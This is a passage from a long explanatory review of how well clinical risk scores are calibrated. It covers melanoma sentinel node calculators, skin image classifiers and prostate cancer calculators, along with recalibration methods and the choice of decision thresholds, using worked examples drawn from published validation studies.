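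The researchers had collected malignant nodules over ten years but benign ones over only two, so 12% of their sample was malignant, compared with about 1.1% of nodules of this size in ordinary practice. To test calibration, they resampled the benign nodules, using many of them repeatedly, until the share of cancers was 1.1%. After this correction, nodules with an average predicted risk of 25% had an actual risk of 5%.

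Without the correction, the program would have seemed to underestimate risk rather than overestimate it. The resampling multiplied the benign nodules by about 12, and without it the actual risk would have appeared to be roughly 39% instead of 5%. The conclusion therefore depends on the figure of 1.1%, which may be a little low because it counts only stage 1 cancers. Even if the true figure were 2%, the actual risk for those nodules would be only about 9%, far below 25%.

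The program might still be useful with a different cut-off. At 17%, it cleared as many benign nodules as the Brock model does at 10%, and it caught 57% of the cancers, compared with 49% for the Brock model. But the British guideline's 10% threshold was written for the Brock model. A hospital that switched from the Brock score to the program's and kept that threshold would send more patients with benign nodules for further tests, even though the program ranks nodules at least as well.

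## Validation of melanoma calculators and skin image classifiers

Guidelines for sentinel lymph node biopsy set risk thresholds of 5% for considering the operation and 10% for recommending it, so researchers can check a melanoma calculator's accuracy near those thresholds, where errors would change care. Image classifiers, which can help a doctor decide whether to remove a mole, have no such agreed thresholds, and it is often unclear whether their outputs are probabilities.

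### What the lymph node calculators predict

Two free online calculators estimate the probability that a pathologist will find melanoma in the sentinel node if a surgeon removes it. The older one, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSKCC), uses the patient's age and the tumour's thickness, site on the body, ulceration (whether its surface has broken down) and the number of skin layers it has penetrated. Lo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Risk Prediction Calculator for Sentinel Node Positivity in Patients With Melanoma*, built the newer one from 3,477 patients at Melanoma Institute Australia (MIA), 21% of whom had a positive node. It keeps age, thickness and ulceration, but replaces the other two inputs with the melanoma's subtype, how fast its cells are dividing, and whether it has invaded lymph or blood vessels.

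These inputs can reverse a decision based on thickness. For tumours with no other worrying features, the MIA calculator gives a 19% risk to a 25-year-old with a 0.7 mm acral melanoma, a type that grows on palms and soles, and a 1% risk to a 55-year-old with a 2 mm desmoplastic melanoma. American guidelines would recommend the operation only for the second patient. The operation causes complications such as infection, nerve pain or swelling in 6% to 14% of patients, according to Lo and colleagues.

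### Calibration in Arizona

*Validation of risk prediction models for sentinel lymph node metastasis in melanoma* (Mesgarzadeh, Amamoo and colleagues, 2025) tested both calculators in southern Arizona, where sunlight is intense. The patients had a median age of 70 and all had undergone the operation. Of their 712 melanomas, 12.2% had spread to the sentinel node. The MSKCC calculator was almost perfectly calibrated, with an intercept of −0.04 and a slope of 0.96. The MIA calculator had an intercept of −0.32 and a slope of 0.50.

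A slope of 0.50 means that predictions are twice as spread out, on the log-odds scale, as the true risks. If such a calculator is accurate at a predicted risk of 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 2% has a true risk of about 4.5%, and one with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of about 21%. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% would skip the operation, although her true risk of about 6% is high enough to discuss it.

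The intercept of −0.32 makes sense only as calibration-in-the-large, which would mean the predicted odds were on average about 1.4 times too high. If it belonged to the same equation as the slope, a predicted risk of 5% would mean a true risk of 14%, but only 3.3% of the melanomas that scored under 5% had a positive node.

The table shows what would have happened if surgeons had operated only when the predicted risk was at or above each threshold. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Mesgarzadeh and colleagues published, and for each calculator they include only the melanomas with complete data.

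| Calculator and threshold | Operations avoided | Positive nodes missed | Net operations avoided per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIA, 5% | 153 of 610 | 5 of 76 | 9 |
| MSKCC, 5% | 116 of 638 | 3 of 76 | 9 |
| MIA, 10% | 337 of 610 | 17 of 76 | 27 |
| MSKCC, 10% | 358 of 638 | 22 of 76 | 22 |

The last column subtracts a penalty for missed nodes. With the MIA calculator at 5%, surgeons would have avoided 148 needless operations and missed 5 positive nodes. A 5% threshold counts each missed node as equal to 19 needless operations, so the net saving is 148 − 5 × 19 = 53 operations, or about 9 per 100. Mesgarzadeh and colleagues describe this figure as operations avoided without missing a positive node, which is easy to misread because 5 positive nodes were missed.

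The better-calibrated calculator did not lead to better decisions, which may be because the MIA calculator's predictions were about right near both the 5% and 10% thresholds. Of the melanomas it gave a risk under 5%, 3.3% had a positive node, as did 6.5% of those it put between 5% and 10%. Its overestimates must have been mostly above 10%, where patients are offered the operation anyway. A minority of very high predictions may explain much of the low slope.

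Results by age are less reassuring but also less certain. Among patients under 50, 23% had positive nodes, nearly twice the overall rate. In this group, using the MSKCC calculator at the 5% threshold was worse than operating on everyone, by the equivalent of 17 needless operations per 100, but that figure comes from one missed node among the ten patients who scored below 5%. Of the 33 who scored below 10%, 4 had a positive node, which is slightly better evidence that the calculator underestimates risk in younger people.

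The poor slope is probably not typical of the MIA calculator. Its developers tested it on 15,731 patients from four continents and found an intercept of 0.01 and a slope of 1.03 (Lo, Gjorup and colleagues, 2025, *Global Applicability of a Risk Prediction Tool for Sentinel Node Positivity*). Judging by the confidence intervals, they may have fitted a line to the average risks of groups of patients, as in the 2020 paper, so their slope is not strictly comparable with Arizona's. But that method would also have produced a poor slope if the predictions were generally twice as spread out as they should be.

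### Why studies disagree about usefulness

Hardly anyone disputes that these calculators rank patients fairly well. A meta-analysis of 21 such models found strong discrimination, according to Practical Dermatology's *Meta-Analysis Validates SLNB Prediction Tools* (2025). There is disagreement about whether following a calculator leads to better results than operating on every eligible patient.

Hosein, Drebin and colleagues (2023), in *Are the MIA and MSKCC nomograms useful in selecting patients with melanoma*, calculated net benefit from published validation data. The MIA calculator did better than operating on everyone at a threshold of 9%, but worse at 5% to 8% and at 10%. The MSKCC calculator did better at 5%, 9% and 10%, but worse at 6% to 8%. Any gains amounted to 1 to 3 operations per 100 patients. There is no obvious clinical reason for a calculator to be harmful at 8%, helpful at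 9% and harmful again at 10%. The true differences were probably close to zero, and whether they appeared as benefit or harm was due to chance.

Drebin, Hosein and colleagues (2023) at the New York hospital then examined 2,464 of the hospital's cases in *Clinical Utility of Melanoma Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy Nomograms*. They found that neither calculator was of real use at thresholds up to 10%, although a third, the Friedman model, avoided a net 6 operations per 100 at 10%. *Population-based validation of the MIA and MSKCC tools* (Olofsson Bagge, Mikiver and colleagues, 2024) reported an intermediate result for 10,089 patients in Sweden's national registry. Both calculators were well calibrated, and using them brought no gain at a threshold of 5% but some from 7% upwards. The gain was largest for melanomas between 1 and 2 mm thick, where the calculators avoided a net 7 or 8 operations per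 100 at a threshold of 10%.

The table orders the three cohorts by how many patients had a positive node and gives the net operations avoided per 100 patients, compared with operating on everyone. The New York figures come from Crosby, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarkers in Melanoma*.

| Cohort | Positive nodes | MIA at 5% | MSKCC at 5% | MIA at 10% | MSKCC at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
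| Arizona | 12% | 9 | 9 | 27 | 22 |
| Sweden | 18% | no gain | no gain | gain | gain |
| New York | 23% | −2 | −5 | 0.4 | −4 |

A negative number means that the missed nodes outweighed the operations avoided. Crosby and colleagues interpret the negative numbers differently, as showing that more patients had an unnecessary operation with the calculators than would have if surgeons had operated on everyone. That cannot happen, because a calculator can only remove patients from the list for surgery.

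Prevalence explains much of the difference between the New York and Arizona results. In New York, 13 of the 210 patients with an MIA score under 5% had a positive node (6.2%), compared with 5 of 153 in Arizona (3.3%). In Arizona, the calculator therefore passes Hoessly's test against operating on everyone at a 5% threshold, but it fails in New York. If we raised the odds of every Arizona patient until 23% of them had positive nodes, the rate in the low-scoring group would rise from 3.3% to about 6.6%, close to the New York rate.

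That calculation assumes that the extra risk comes from something the calculator does not measure. If New York's patients had thicker tumours, the calculator would give them higher scores, and few would fall below 5%. This also seems to have happened, because 25% of the Arizona melanomas scored under 5%, compared with 9% of those in New York. With so few patients below the threshold, even a perfect calculator would prevent few operations there. Drebin and colleagues also found that the MSKCC calculator underestimated risk. Underestimation can make a score worse than treating everyone when the event rate is above the treatment threshold, and all three cohorts had event rates above both the 5% and 10% thresholds.

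The disagreement at 5% also depends on very few patients. If 3 of New York's 13 missed nodes had been negative, the result there would have favored the MIA calculator, and 3 more missed nodes in Arizona would have turned that result against it. Both observed rates are statistically compatible with a true rate of 5%.

A surgeon's risk threshold determines how many needless operations must be avoided to justify missing one positive node. In the original MIA study, Lo and colleagues chose a cut-off that caught 95% of the positive nodes. It would have spared 608 patients a needless operation and missed about 36 positive nodes, which is about 17 operations avoided per missed node. That is well above the nine that a surgeon with a 10% threshold would require, but slightly below the nineteen required by a surgeon with a 5% threshold.

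Lo and colleagues, however, compared the calculator with a guideline rather than with operating on everyone. At the same sensitivity, the guideline's rule of operating on melanomas thicker than 1 mm would have spared 12% of the patients without a positive node, and the calculator would have spared 22%. Crosby and colleagues reported that in New York, a slightly broader rule that also included the riskier thin melanomas did better than both calculators at 5% and 10%. A calculator can therefore be better than one hospital's current practice and worse than another's.

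A useless calculator can look excellent when it is compared with the wrong alternative. Mesgarzadeh and colleagues also tested a University of Colorado calculator on 201 patients with thin melanomas, 10 of whom (5%) had a positive node. At a 10% threshold, it recommended operating on three patients, none of whom had a positive node, and missed all ten who did. Yet it had the best result in the study, a net 49 operations avoided per 100 patients. That figure compares the calculator with operating on all 201 patients, which nobody using a 10% threshold would do in a group with a 5% risk. Operating on none of them would have avoided a net 50 per 100.

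The studies also include only patients who had the operation, so they show how many operations a calculator would have cancelled but not how many it would have added, such as for the 25-year-old with the thin acral melanoma. They therefore provide much more evidence about over-treatment than about under-treatment. As with the prostate and lung calculators, selection may also make low scores look too low.

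Finally, the version of the "MIA calculator" varies between studies. Varey, Gjorup and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predicting sentinel node positivity in patients with primary cutaneous melanoma* that the calculator consists of eight models, which use three to six inputs depending on what the doctor knows. The Swedish registry lacked one input and had only a simplified version of another. In the four-continent cohort, the AUC was 0.73 for patients with all six inputs and 0.70 for those with only three.

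### When a classifier's output is not a probability

An image classifier is usually a neural network that computes a number for each possible diagnosis. A last step converts these numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but the conversion doesn't ensure that they match how often each diagnosis occurs. If a network assigns each of 100 moles a value of 0.30 for melanoma, the number that are melanomas may not be close to 30.

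Training pushes a classifier's outputs towards real frequencies, but imperfectly. A large network can fit its training images so closely that further training keeps moving its outputs towards 0 and 1, making them more extreme than its accuracy on new images justifies. The training formula also affects calibration, as with GLHF-Net. Even a network that avoids both problems learns the rate of melanoma among its training images, which may be very different from the rate in a clinic.

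Some commercial products, such as FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer Pro, clearly present their output as a score. Moleanalyzer Pro gives each lesion a value between 0 and 1, and researchers in two prospective studies counted 0.5 or more as malignant. It is more sensible to treat 0.5 as a point on a ranking scale than as a 50% risk, because a cut-off at 50% risk would imply that missing a melanoma is no worse than removing a harmless mole. In one of the studies, the program flagged 52 of 228 lesions, including 31 of the 38 melanomas. These results are useful, but a patient with a score of 0.3 can't learn her risk from them.

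### Correcting for how common melanoma is

Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles, and its outputs are well calibrated for that mix, so the training images with an output of 80% include four melanomas for every benign mole. A clinic then uses the classifier on patients' moles, only 2% of which are melanomas, so there are 49 benign moles for each melanoma instead of one. Among moles with an output of 80%, there are now 4 melanomas for every 49 benign moles, and the true risk is 4/53, or 7.5%.

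The general rule is

corrected odds = output odds × (odds of melanoma in the clinic) / (odds of melanoma in the training images)

In this example the multiplier is (2/98)/(50/50), or about 0.02:

| Classifier's output | True risk where 2% of moles are melanomas |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 28% |

A dermatologist who wants to biopsy moles with a risk of at least 10% should therefore set the cut-off at an output of about 84%. If she sets it at 10%, she will biopsy moles with a true risk as low as about 1 in 440. A classifier underestimates risk when developers train it where melanoma is rare and a specialist clinic then uses it. With 2% melanomas in training and 20% in the clinic, an output of 5% means a true risk of 39%, and a doctor who took the output literally might send the patient home.

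The correction adds the same amount to every prediction on the log-odds scale, so it changes neither the ranking nor the AUC. Researchers in other fields use it routinely. For example, *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, a study of low blood sodium in older adults, describes models trained on one case for every four controls. The researchers then shifted the predictions to fit a population where about 0.11% had the condition. An uncorrected prediction of 50% would have meant a risk of about 0.4%.

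The method assumes that the outputs were calibrated for the training mix, so it will not fix an overconfident network. It also assumes that the melanomas and benign lesions in the clinic look like those in the training images. This second assumption fails if the benign training images show moles suspicious enough for a dermatologist to remove, while the clinic's patients mostly bring harmless freckles. A classifier that covers many diagnoses needs a correction for each one. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied such an adjustment for a Google model moving from telemedicine cases to photographs taken by patients or clinic staff.

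### What the prospective studies measure

In a prospective study, doctors and classifiers assess patients as they arrive, which is more realistic than testing them on old images. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis in *JAMA Dermatology*, combined 11 such studies with more than 2,500 patients. AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists.

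Only one of the studies reported how accurate dermatologists were when they used AI. The meta-analysis gives their sensitivity as 91.9%, but this seems to be an error, because by its own counts they caught all 38 melanomas. Their specificity was 83.7%, compared with 72.1% without AI. The result is encouraging, but the study included only 38 melanomas.

The meta-analysis assessed sensitivity, specificity and two measures of accuracy, but not calibration. Its results therefore show how often classifiers gave the wrong answer at a particular cut-off, without showing whether an output of 0.3 meant a 30% risk.

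The settings also differed so much that the same output could hardly have meant the same risk of melanoma in all of them. The share of lesions that were melanomas ranged from about 2% to 42% across groups. In nine of the 11 studies, researchers had preselected lesions that were pigmented or already looked suspicious. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues think this made sensitivity look higher and specificity lower than they would be in everyday practice.

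The prospective study PROVE-AI shows that a classifier can be useful without calibrated outputs. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PROVE-AI researchers set a cut-off in advance to catch 95% of melanomas, and that it caught 96.8%, with a specificity of 37.4%. The classifier flagged 410 of the 603 lesions, 92 of which were melanomas, and missed 3 melanomas among the other 193. A flagged lesion had a 22% chance of being a melanoma, and an unflagged one had a 1.6% chance. A dermatologist who would biopsy a lesion at a 5% or 10% chance of melanoma would have done better using this cut-off than removing every lesion or none.

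But those percentages come from a group in which 16% of the lesions were melanomas. In a clinic where only 2% were melanomas, a flagged lesion would have only a 3% chance of being melanoma at the same sensitivity and specificity. The classifier would label each lesion as before, but automatically biopsying flagged lesions would now be over-treatment for anyone with a 5% threshold. Pham and colleagues therefore want studies to report calibration, along with predictive values at the observed prevalence.

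### Wrong answers and wrong probabilities

Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, tested three AI systems and 652 physicians on cases that deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. Dermatology Times reported the results in *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine 74.2% of the time. PanDerm, a recent model pretrained on more than two million images, was correct 72.2% of the time from the image alone, and an older network 56.7%. Adding clinical photographs and patient details lowered PanDerm's accuracy to 66.3%, partly because those photographs differed from the ones in its training data.

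On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, the image-only PanDerm had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. Its sensitivity must therefore have been about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. Physicians missed fewer but wrongly flagged more benign lesions, so a clinic that relied on PanDerm instead would do fewer needless biopsies but miss more cancers.

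These figures do not show why PanDerm missed the cancers. A lower cut-off would catch any that it ranked above most benign lesions, but only a better model would help with those it ranked among the benign ones. The missed cancers apparently included acral melanomas, which were scarce in the training data. This suggests that PanDerm ranked at least some of the missed cancers among the benign lesions.

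The same distinction applies when a classifier moves to new hospitals and cameras. Pham and colleagues describe an international competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. That fall alone does not show whether the algorithm's probabilities also became too high. If a classifier's accuracy fell that much and its average confidence also fell from 82% to 59%, its probabilities would still be right on average, and a doctor could see that she should rely on it less. If its confidence stayed at 82%, its probabilities would be 23 points too high and she would have no such warning. Such overconfidence is a particular danger with diagnoses missing from the training images, because the outputs for the known diagnoses must still add up to 1.

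A broader prospective test at eight German university hospitals included four camera set-ups, rare subtypes and unusual body sites. Pham and colleagues report that the algorithm had higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the dermatologists. This could be because its outputs were inflated or because its cut-off was deliberately cautious. Finding out which would require comparing the outputs with the biopsy results at each hospital.

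Much of the evidence on skin tone concerns diagnostic errors. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested three skin apps and ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o, now an old model) on 102 photographs. Overall, the apps diagnosed 25% of the images of the lightest skin correctly and 18% of those of the darkest. They detected 43% of the cancers on the lightest skin, 56% on intermediate skin and 41% on the darkest, differences that could be due to chance. When an app classified a lesion as malignant, it was right about two-thirds of the time, but only because half the images showed cancer. If 2% of the images had shown cancer, it would have been right about 3% of the time.

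Shah and Agarwal also cite an earlier test of three algorithms on the same image collection, in which AUCs were 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest. Recalibration cannot close this gap, because it does not improve how the algorithms rank lesions by risk. Pham and colleagues report that further training on more diverse images narrowed the gap.

A classifier that ranked lesions equally well on all skin tones could still give wrong probabilities, because skin cancer is less common in people with darker skin. Suppose 4% of the lesions on light skin are melanomas but only 0.5% of those on dark skin, and a classifier trained on light skin gives a lesion a 20% probability of melanoma. On dark skin, the same output would mean a risk of about 3%, and a doctor who relied on the 20% figure would do needless biopsies. If the training data included few acral melanomas, the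 classifier could also give them probabilities that are far too low, which would add to the delays in diagnosis that already affect people with darker skin.

Testing whether a classifier's output corresponds to the same melanoma risk across racial groups requires enough melanomas in each group. In PROVE-AI, 96% of the 435 participants were White, which leaves about 17 who were not. At the study's overall melanoma rate, those 17 would have had about four melanomas, far too few for this comparison.

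## Why scores lose calibration and what recalibration repairs

The two calculators in the Salzburg study ranked men about equally well, but one overestimated their risk and the other underestimated it. Anyone with the data could correct both formulas in minutes. Whether the corrected versions would work at another hospital depends on why the originals were miscalibrated.

### Causes of miscalibration

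The simplest cause of lost calibration is a cancer rate that differs from the rate in the group used to build the model. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Based Predictive Models for Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, models overestimate risk where cancer is rarer than in that group and underestimate it where cancer is more common. As with the melanoma calculators, the error comes only from the part of the difference that the model's inputs don't capture. For example, using national incidence rates overestimated breast cancer risk in British women of South Asian and African ancestry.

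The older Rotterdam calculators, which do not use MRI, show how large the remaining error can be. They were developed with data from the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), mostly from men taking part in screening. Davik, Remmers and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing prostate biopsies and magnetic resonance imaging with prostate cancer risk stratification*, tested them on 303 men at a referral hospital in Trondheim, Norway, 41% of whom had clinically significant cancer. The calculators take PSA into account, and the Norwegian men's median PSA was about twice as high as in Rotterdam, but the predicted odds were still only about a quarter of the actual odds.

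Patients can also differ in ways that a risk calculator doesn't account for. In one group of Chicago hospitals, doctors usually considered the Prostate Health Index, a more advanced blood test than PSA, before ordering an MRI or a biopsy. More than 30% of the men who had an MRI did not go on to have a biopsy. Among the 1,507 men who did, 48% had significant cancer, and all four calculators in *Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Risk Calculators to Predict Prostate Cancer Risk* tended to underestimate risk. The index influenced who had a biopsy, but none of the calculators included it.

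The selection of patients used to develop a model can also lead to over-treatment. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the probability that a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely ever to cause harm. Its developers used patients from ordinary clinics, who usually come for a specific reason and have aggressive disease more often than men whose cancers are found by screening. For screened men, the model therefore underestimated the probability that the cancer was indolent. A man who relied on it would think his cancer more dangerous than it was, and might choose surgery over active surveillance.

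A score can lose calibration when the same input is recorded differently in a new setting. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial calculator, built from the placebo group of a large trial, underestimated risk in both the North American and the European patients of a later collaboration between hospitals. Swaminathan and colleagues report that Ankerst and colleagues attributed this partly to how family history was recorded. Research staff ask every man and count even a harmless cancer in an elderly uncle, whereas hospital doctors tend to record only striking cases, such as a father with aggressive cancer at a young age. A recorded family history therefore indicates more risk in hospital patients than it did in the trial, and the calculator gives it too little weight.

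Giving family history too little weight probably affects predictions for the men who have one more than it affects the average prediction. Suppose 10% of men have a family history on record, which doubles their odds of cancer, but the calculator multiplies those odds by only 1.3. If the other men have a 30% risk, the calculator gives those with a family history 36% instead of 46%. That is a serious error for them, but it lowers the average prediction by only one percentage point.

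The cancer rate at a given MRI score varies between places too. Among men with a PI-RADS score of 4, 52% had significant cancer in Trondheim, 58% in Paesano and colleagues' study in Argentina, Spain and Chile, and 30% in Grießner and colleagues' study of men having a first biopsy in Salzburg. The patients and biopsy methods also differed, but a calculator that gives every PI-RADS 4 the same weight is unlikely to be accurate in all of these places.

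Overfitting arises while a score is being developed. A model built on few patients picks up chance patterns along with real ones, and the chance patterns make its predictions too extreme. Its calibration slope in new patients is therefore below 1. The testicular cancer model that Van Calster and Vickers built on only 150 men is a likely example.

Finally, medical practice has changed since the Prevention Trial. Doctors now take twelve samples per biopsy instead of six, and pathologists classify more tumours as high-grade. Both changes increase the number of significant cancers found, even when the men's health is the same. Because they affect all men's results, they are more likely than family history to explain why the calculator underestimates risk overall.

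### Repairs, from one number to a curve

Recalibration keeps the score's formula and converts its output into a new risk estimate. Russell's 2020 University of Washington thesis, *Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines to Improve the Clinical Utility*, compares several ways to do this.

| Repair | What it does to the log-odds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | Adds the same amount to every prediction | Predictions for a representative group, and the group's total number of cancers |
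| Refit intercept and slope | Also stretches or squeezes the predictions | Each patient's prediction and outcome, over a wide range of risks |
| Fit a flexible curve | Corrects different levels of risk by different amounts | Many patients with and without cancer at every level of risk |
| Target the threshold | Fits two straight lines that meet at a point chosen with the threshold in mind | An agreed threshold, and many patients with risks near it |

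The Rotterdam calculators in Trondheim needed the first repair. Their calibration-in-the-large for significant cancer was 1.44, so the correction adds 1.44 to every man's log-odds. For a man with a predicted risk of 5%:

- odds = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and log-odds = ln(0.053) = −2.94
- corrected log-odds = −2.94 + 1.44 = −1.50
- corrected odds = e^(−1.50) = 0.22, and corrected risk = 0.22/1.22 = 18%

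At a 10% threshold, he would have skipped further tests before the correction and would have them after it.

An intercept shift needs the least data because it estimates only one number, but it still needs a fair amount. Davik and colleagues calculated in advance that about 300 men would give a confidence interval of roughly 0.28 on either side of the estimate. A corrected risk of 10% could then be anything from 8% to 13%, which makes it hard for a clinic with a 10% threshold to know whether a patient is above or below it.

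The second repair uses the equation

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where b is the calibration slope. In Trondheim the slope was 0.81, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02. Davik and colleagues corrected only the intercept, which is defensible because the interval includes 1. If the slope really is 0.81, the lowest corrected risks are still slightly too low, and those belong to the men who would go without an MRI. The early results were good all the same. With cut-offs of 10% for significant cancer and 20% for any cancer, the corrected calculators would have avoided 47 of the 303 scans and missed one of the 125 significant cancers. But these were the same men whose results had supplied the correction, so the test was a little too easy.

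A straight line cannot fix a score that is accurate for low risks and far too high for high ones. Beta recalibration, which Russell also describes, adds one more number so that the two ends can move by different amounts:

new log-odds = a + b × ln(p) − c × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the original risk, and when b equals c this reduces to the previous equation. Even more flexible curves can fit almost any pattern, including one due only to chance, so recalibration can introduce the overfitting it was meant to remove.

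None of these repairs improves the ranking, because a conversion that always turns a higher score into a higher risk keeps patients in the same order. Russell requires recalibration to preserve this order, and regards a conversion that reorders patients as a new model. A curve with flat stretches can even lower the AUC slightly, because it gives the same risk to people with different scores. Correcting two groups of patients separately can change how patients in one group rank against those in the other, but that amounts to adding group membership as a predictor. Swaminathan and colleagues note that when the groups are racial, researchers generally disapprove of this unless there is a strong causal reason for it.

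Russell's targeted repair relies on a result from earlier work by Mishra. Among versions of a score that rank patients in the same order, the ones with the highest net benefit at a threshold are exactly those calibrated at that threshold. Once the order is fixed, the only remaining choice is where to divide the patients, and the best place is where the true risk equals the threshold. In simulations that used 500 or 1,000 patients to fit the correction, Russell's method improved net benefit in a variety of settings. It is less suitable for a score that supports several decisions, or for patients who want to choose their own threshold.

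### The ERSPC-MRI calculator

The newer ERSPC-MRI calculator, which the Salzburg study calls the Alberts calculator, was developed on 961 men, 36% of whom had significant cancer. In Trondheim, where 41% did, its calibration-in-the-large was −0.09 and its slope 1.07, so Davik and colleagues left it unchanged. *Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Risk Calculators to Predict Prostate Cancer Risk* later found the same formula well calibrated in Norway and reasonably so in Alabama, but the Norwegian men appear to be the same 303 as in Trondheim, so only the Alabama result would be new evidence.

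Yet according to Paesano and colleagues, the online calculator was reset to a prevalence of about 20% after validation and recalibration in Norway. That figure cannot have come from the 2022 study, because twice that share of its patients had significant cancer and it did not recalibrate this calculator. A later study may be the source. The developers had also considered such a change. Verbeek, Nieboer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing a patient's individual risk of biopsy detectable prostate cancer*, expected doctors to start using the calculator for men at lower risk as MRI became more common, and proposed a small update of the intercept for these men.

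We can estimate the effect of the reset with the prevalence correction for image classifiers. Lowering the prevalence from 36% to 20% multiplies the odds by (20/80)/(36/64), or 0.44, which lowers the log-odds by 0.81. A man whose predicted risk was 20% now has a predicted risk of 10%. Where only 20% of men have significant cancer, the lower figure may well be right, and the original version would have sent some of these men for needless biopsies.

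In Salzburg, where 35% of the men had significant cancer, the online predictions were too low by 1.10 on the log-odds scale. Without the reset, they would have been too low by about 0.29, which could easily be chance. In the group that Paesano and colleagues studied, 56% had significant cancer and the predictions were too low by 2.14. Without the reset, they would still have been too low by 1.33, and the actual odds would be nearly four times the predicted odds. If the estimate is roughly right, the reset explains most of the error in Salzburg but less than half of it in the other group.

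Paesano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rest. Their radiologists used a newer version of PI-RADS, their surgeons took samples through the skin instead of the rectum, and only 5% of their patients had a reassuring MRI, compared with 18% in the group used to build the calculator. The last reason seems a weak explanation for so large an error, because the calculator already takes the MRI score into account and only 28 of the 540 men had a reassuring MRI.

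A correction that suits one clinic can therefore be wrong for another, and a website with a single intercept will misestimate risk for some of its users. Davik and colleagues warn that their corrected Rotterdam calculators will overestimate risk where cancer is less common than it was in Trondheim, and so will spare fewer men a scan or biopsy. Marinus Hagens, of the Netherlands Cancer Institute, told AuntMinnie that urologists who ignore the risk profile of their own population will unfairly deny tests to some men or unfairly subject others to them. A website could reduce the problem by having users enter their hospital's cancer rate.

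### Whether to find the cause first

Swaminathan and colleagues call correcting a score without asking why it was wrong "reflexive recalibration". In their main example, researchers build a model of cancer recurrence at Hospital A. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because pathologists there assess tumours differently, so Hospital B's researchers recalibrate it. If Hospital B's methods are unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original in most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too.

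They also object to the advice that every score be recalibrated to "local" needs, because nobody has defined how local the recalibration must be. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately in each one would be impractical. Knowledge of what causes miscalibration is easier to transfer between hospitals. For example, a hospital that knows how its staff record family history can choose the appropriate prostate calculator without running its own study.

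Recalibration also works only if the recorded outcomes are right. Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 people a 10% risk, so 100 of them have cancer, but they live far from a hospital and doctors diagnose only half of the cancers during the study. The E/O ratio is then 2, and recalibration cuts everyone's estimated risk to 5%. If the threshold for referral is 8%, doctors no longer refer anyone. They then diagnose even fewer cancers, and 5% may also look too high in the next validation study. The error goes the other way in the National Cancer Institute's example of blue-eyed men, whose risk looked high because they had more tests.

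Knowing why a score lost calibration can also show that the threshold needs to change. Recalibrating the Prevention Trial calculator upwards would make it accurately predict what pathologists now report. But if many of the additional cancers matter less, the threshold for a biopsy should rise, as it should when many cancers are overdiagnosed. A clinic that corrected the risks but kept its old threshold would biopsy more men, even though they were no sicker than before.

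Doctors have to treat patients using the risk estimates they have now. Van Calster and colleagues advise considering an update when a validation study finds poor calibration, so that new patients in that setting get more accurate predictions. A man in Buenos Aires whose calculator gives a risk of 10% when his actual risk is close to 50% should not have to wait for a corrected estimate until researchers work out why the calculator is wrong.

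The hospital example is also weaker than it looks. If Hospital B's pathology stays unusual, the recalibrated model is still better for Hospital B's own patients, and the harm comes from using it elsewhere. Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration once somebody has looked into the cause of the error, and they accept that even a partial explanation helps, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. A provisional correction for local use seems better than none when the error is large and the outcome data are trustworthy, but recalibrating could do more harm than leaving the score alone when many cancers may have gone undiagnosed.

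### Moving the threshold instead

A clinic can also keep the score and change its threshold. If the clinic knows the size and direction of the error, this leads to the same decisions as recalibration, but patients still see the wrong risk.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a harder case, in which the clinic knows only that the predictions are off by at most some amount, α, and not in which direction. They choose the threshold that minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the most net benefit the clinic could lose compared with the threshold it would have chosen had it known the true risks behind the scores. For a low threshold t, such as those for most biopsies, the answer is:

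- If α is at most t, keep the threshold at t.
- If α is between t and 2t, lower it to 2t − α.
- If α is 2t or more, treat everyone.

Suppose the threshold is 5% and the predictions may be wrong by up to 8 percentage points. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% could have a true risk from 0% to 12%. At worst, the clinic would biopsy a patient whose true risk is 5 points below the threshold, or skip the biopsy for one whose true risk is 7 points above it. The second error is larger, so the clinic should do the biopsy, and the formula lowers the threshold to 2%. The threshold falls because a risk can't be less than zero. Near 100%, the same reasoning raises the threshold. With errors of up to 40 points, the 70% threshold for lung nodule surgery would become 80%.

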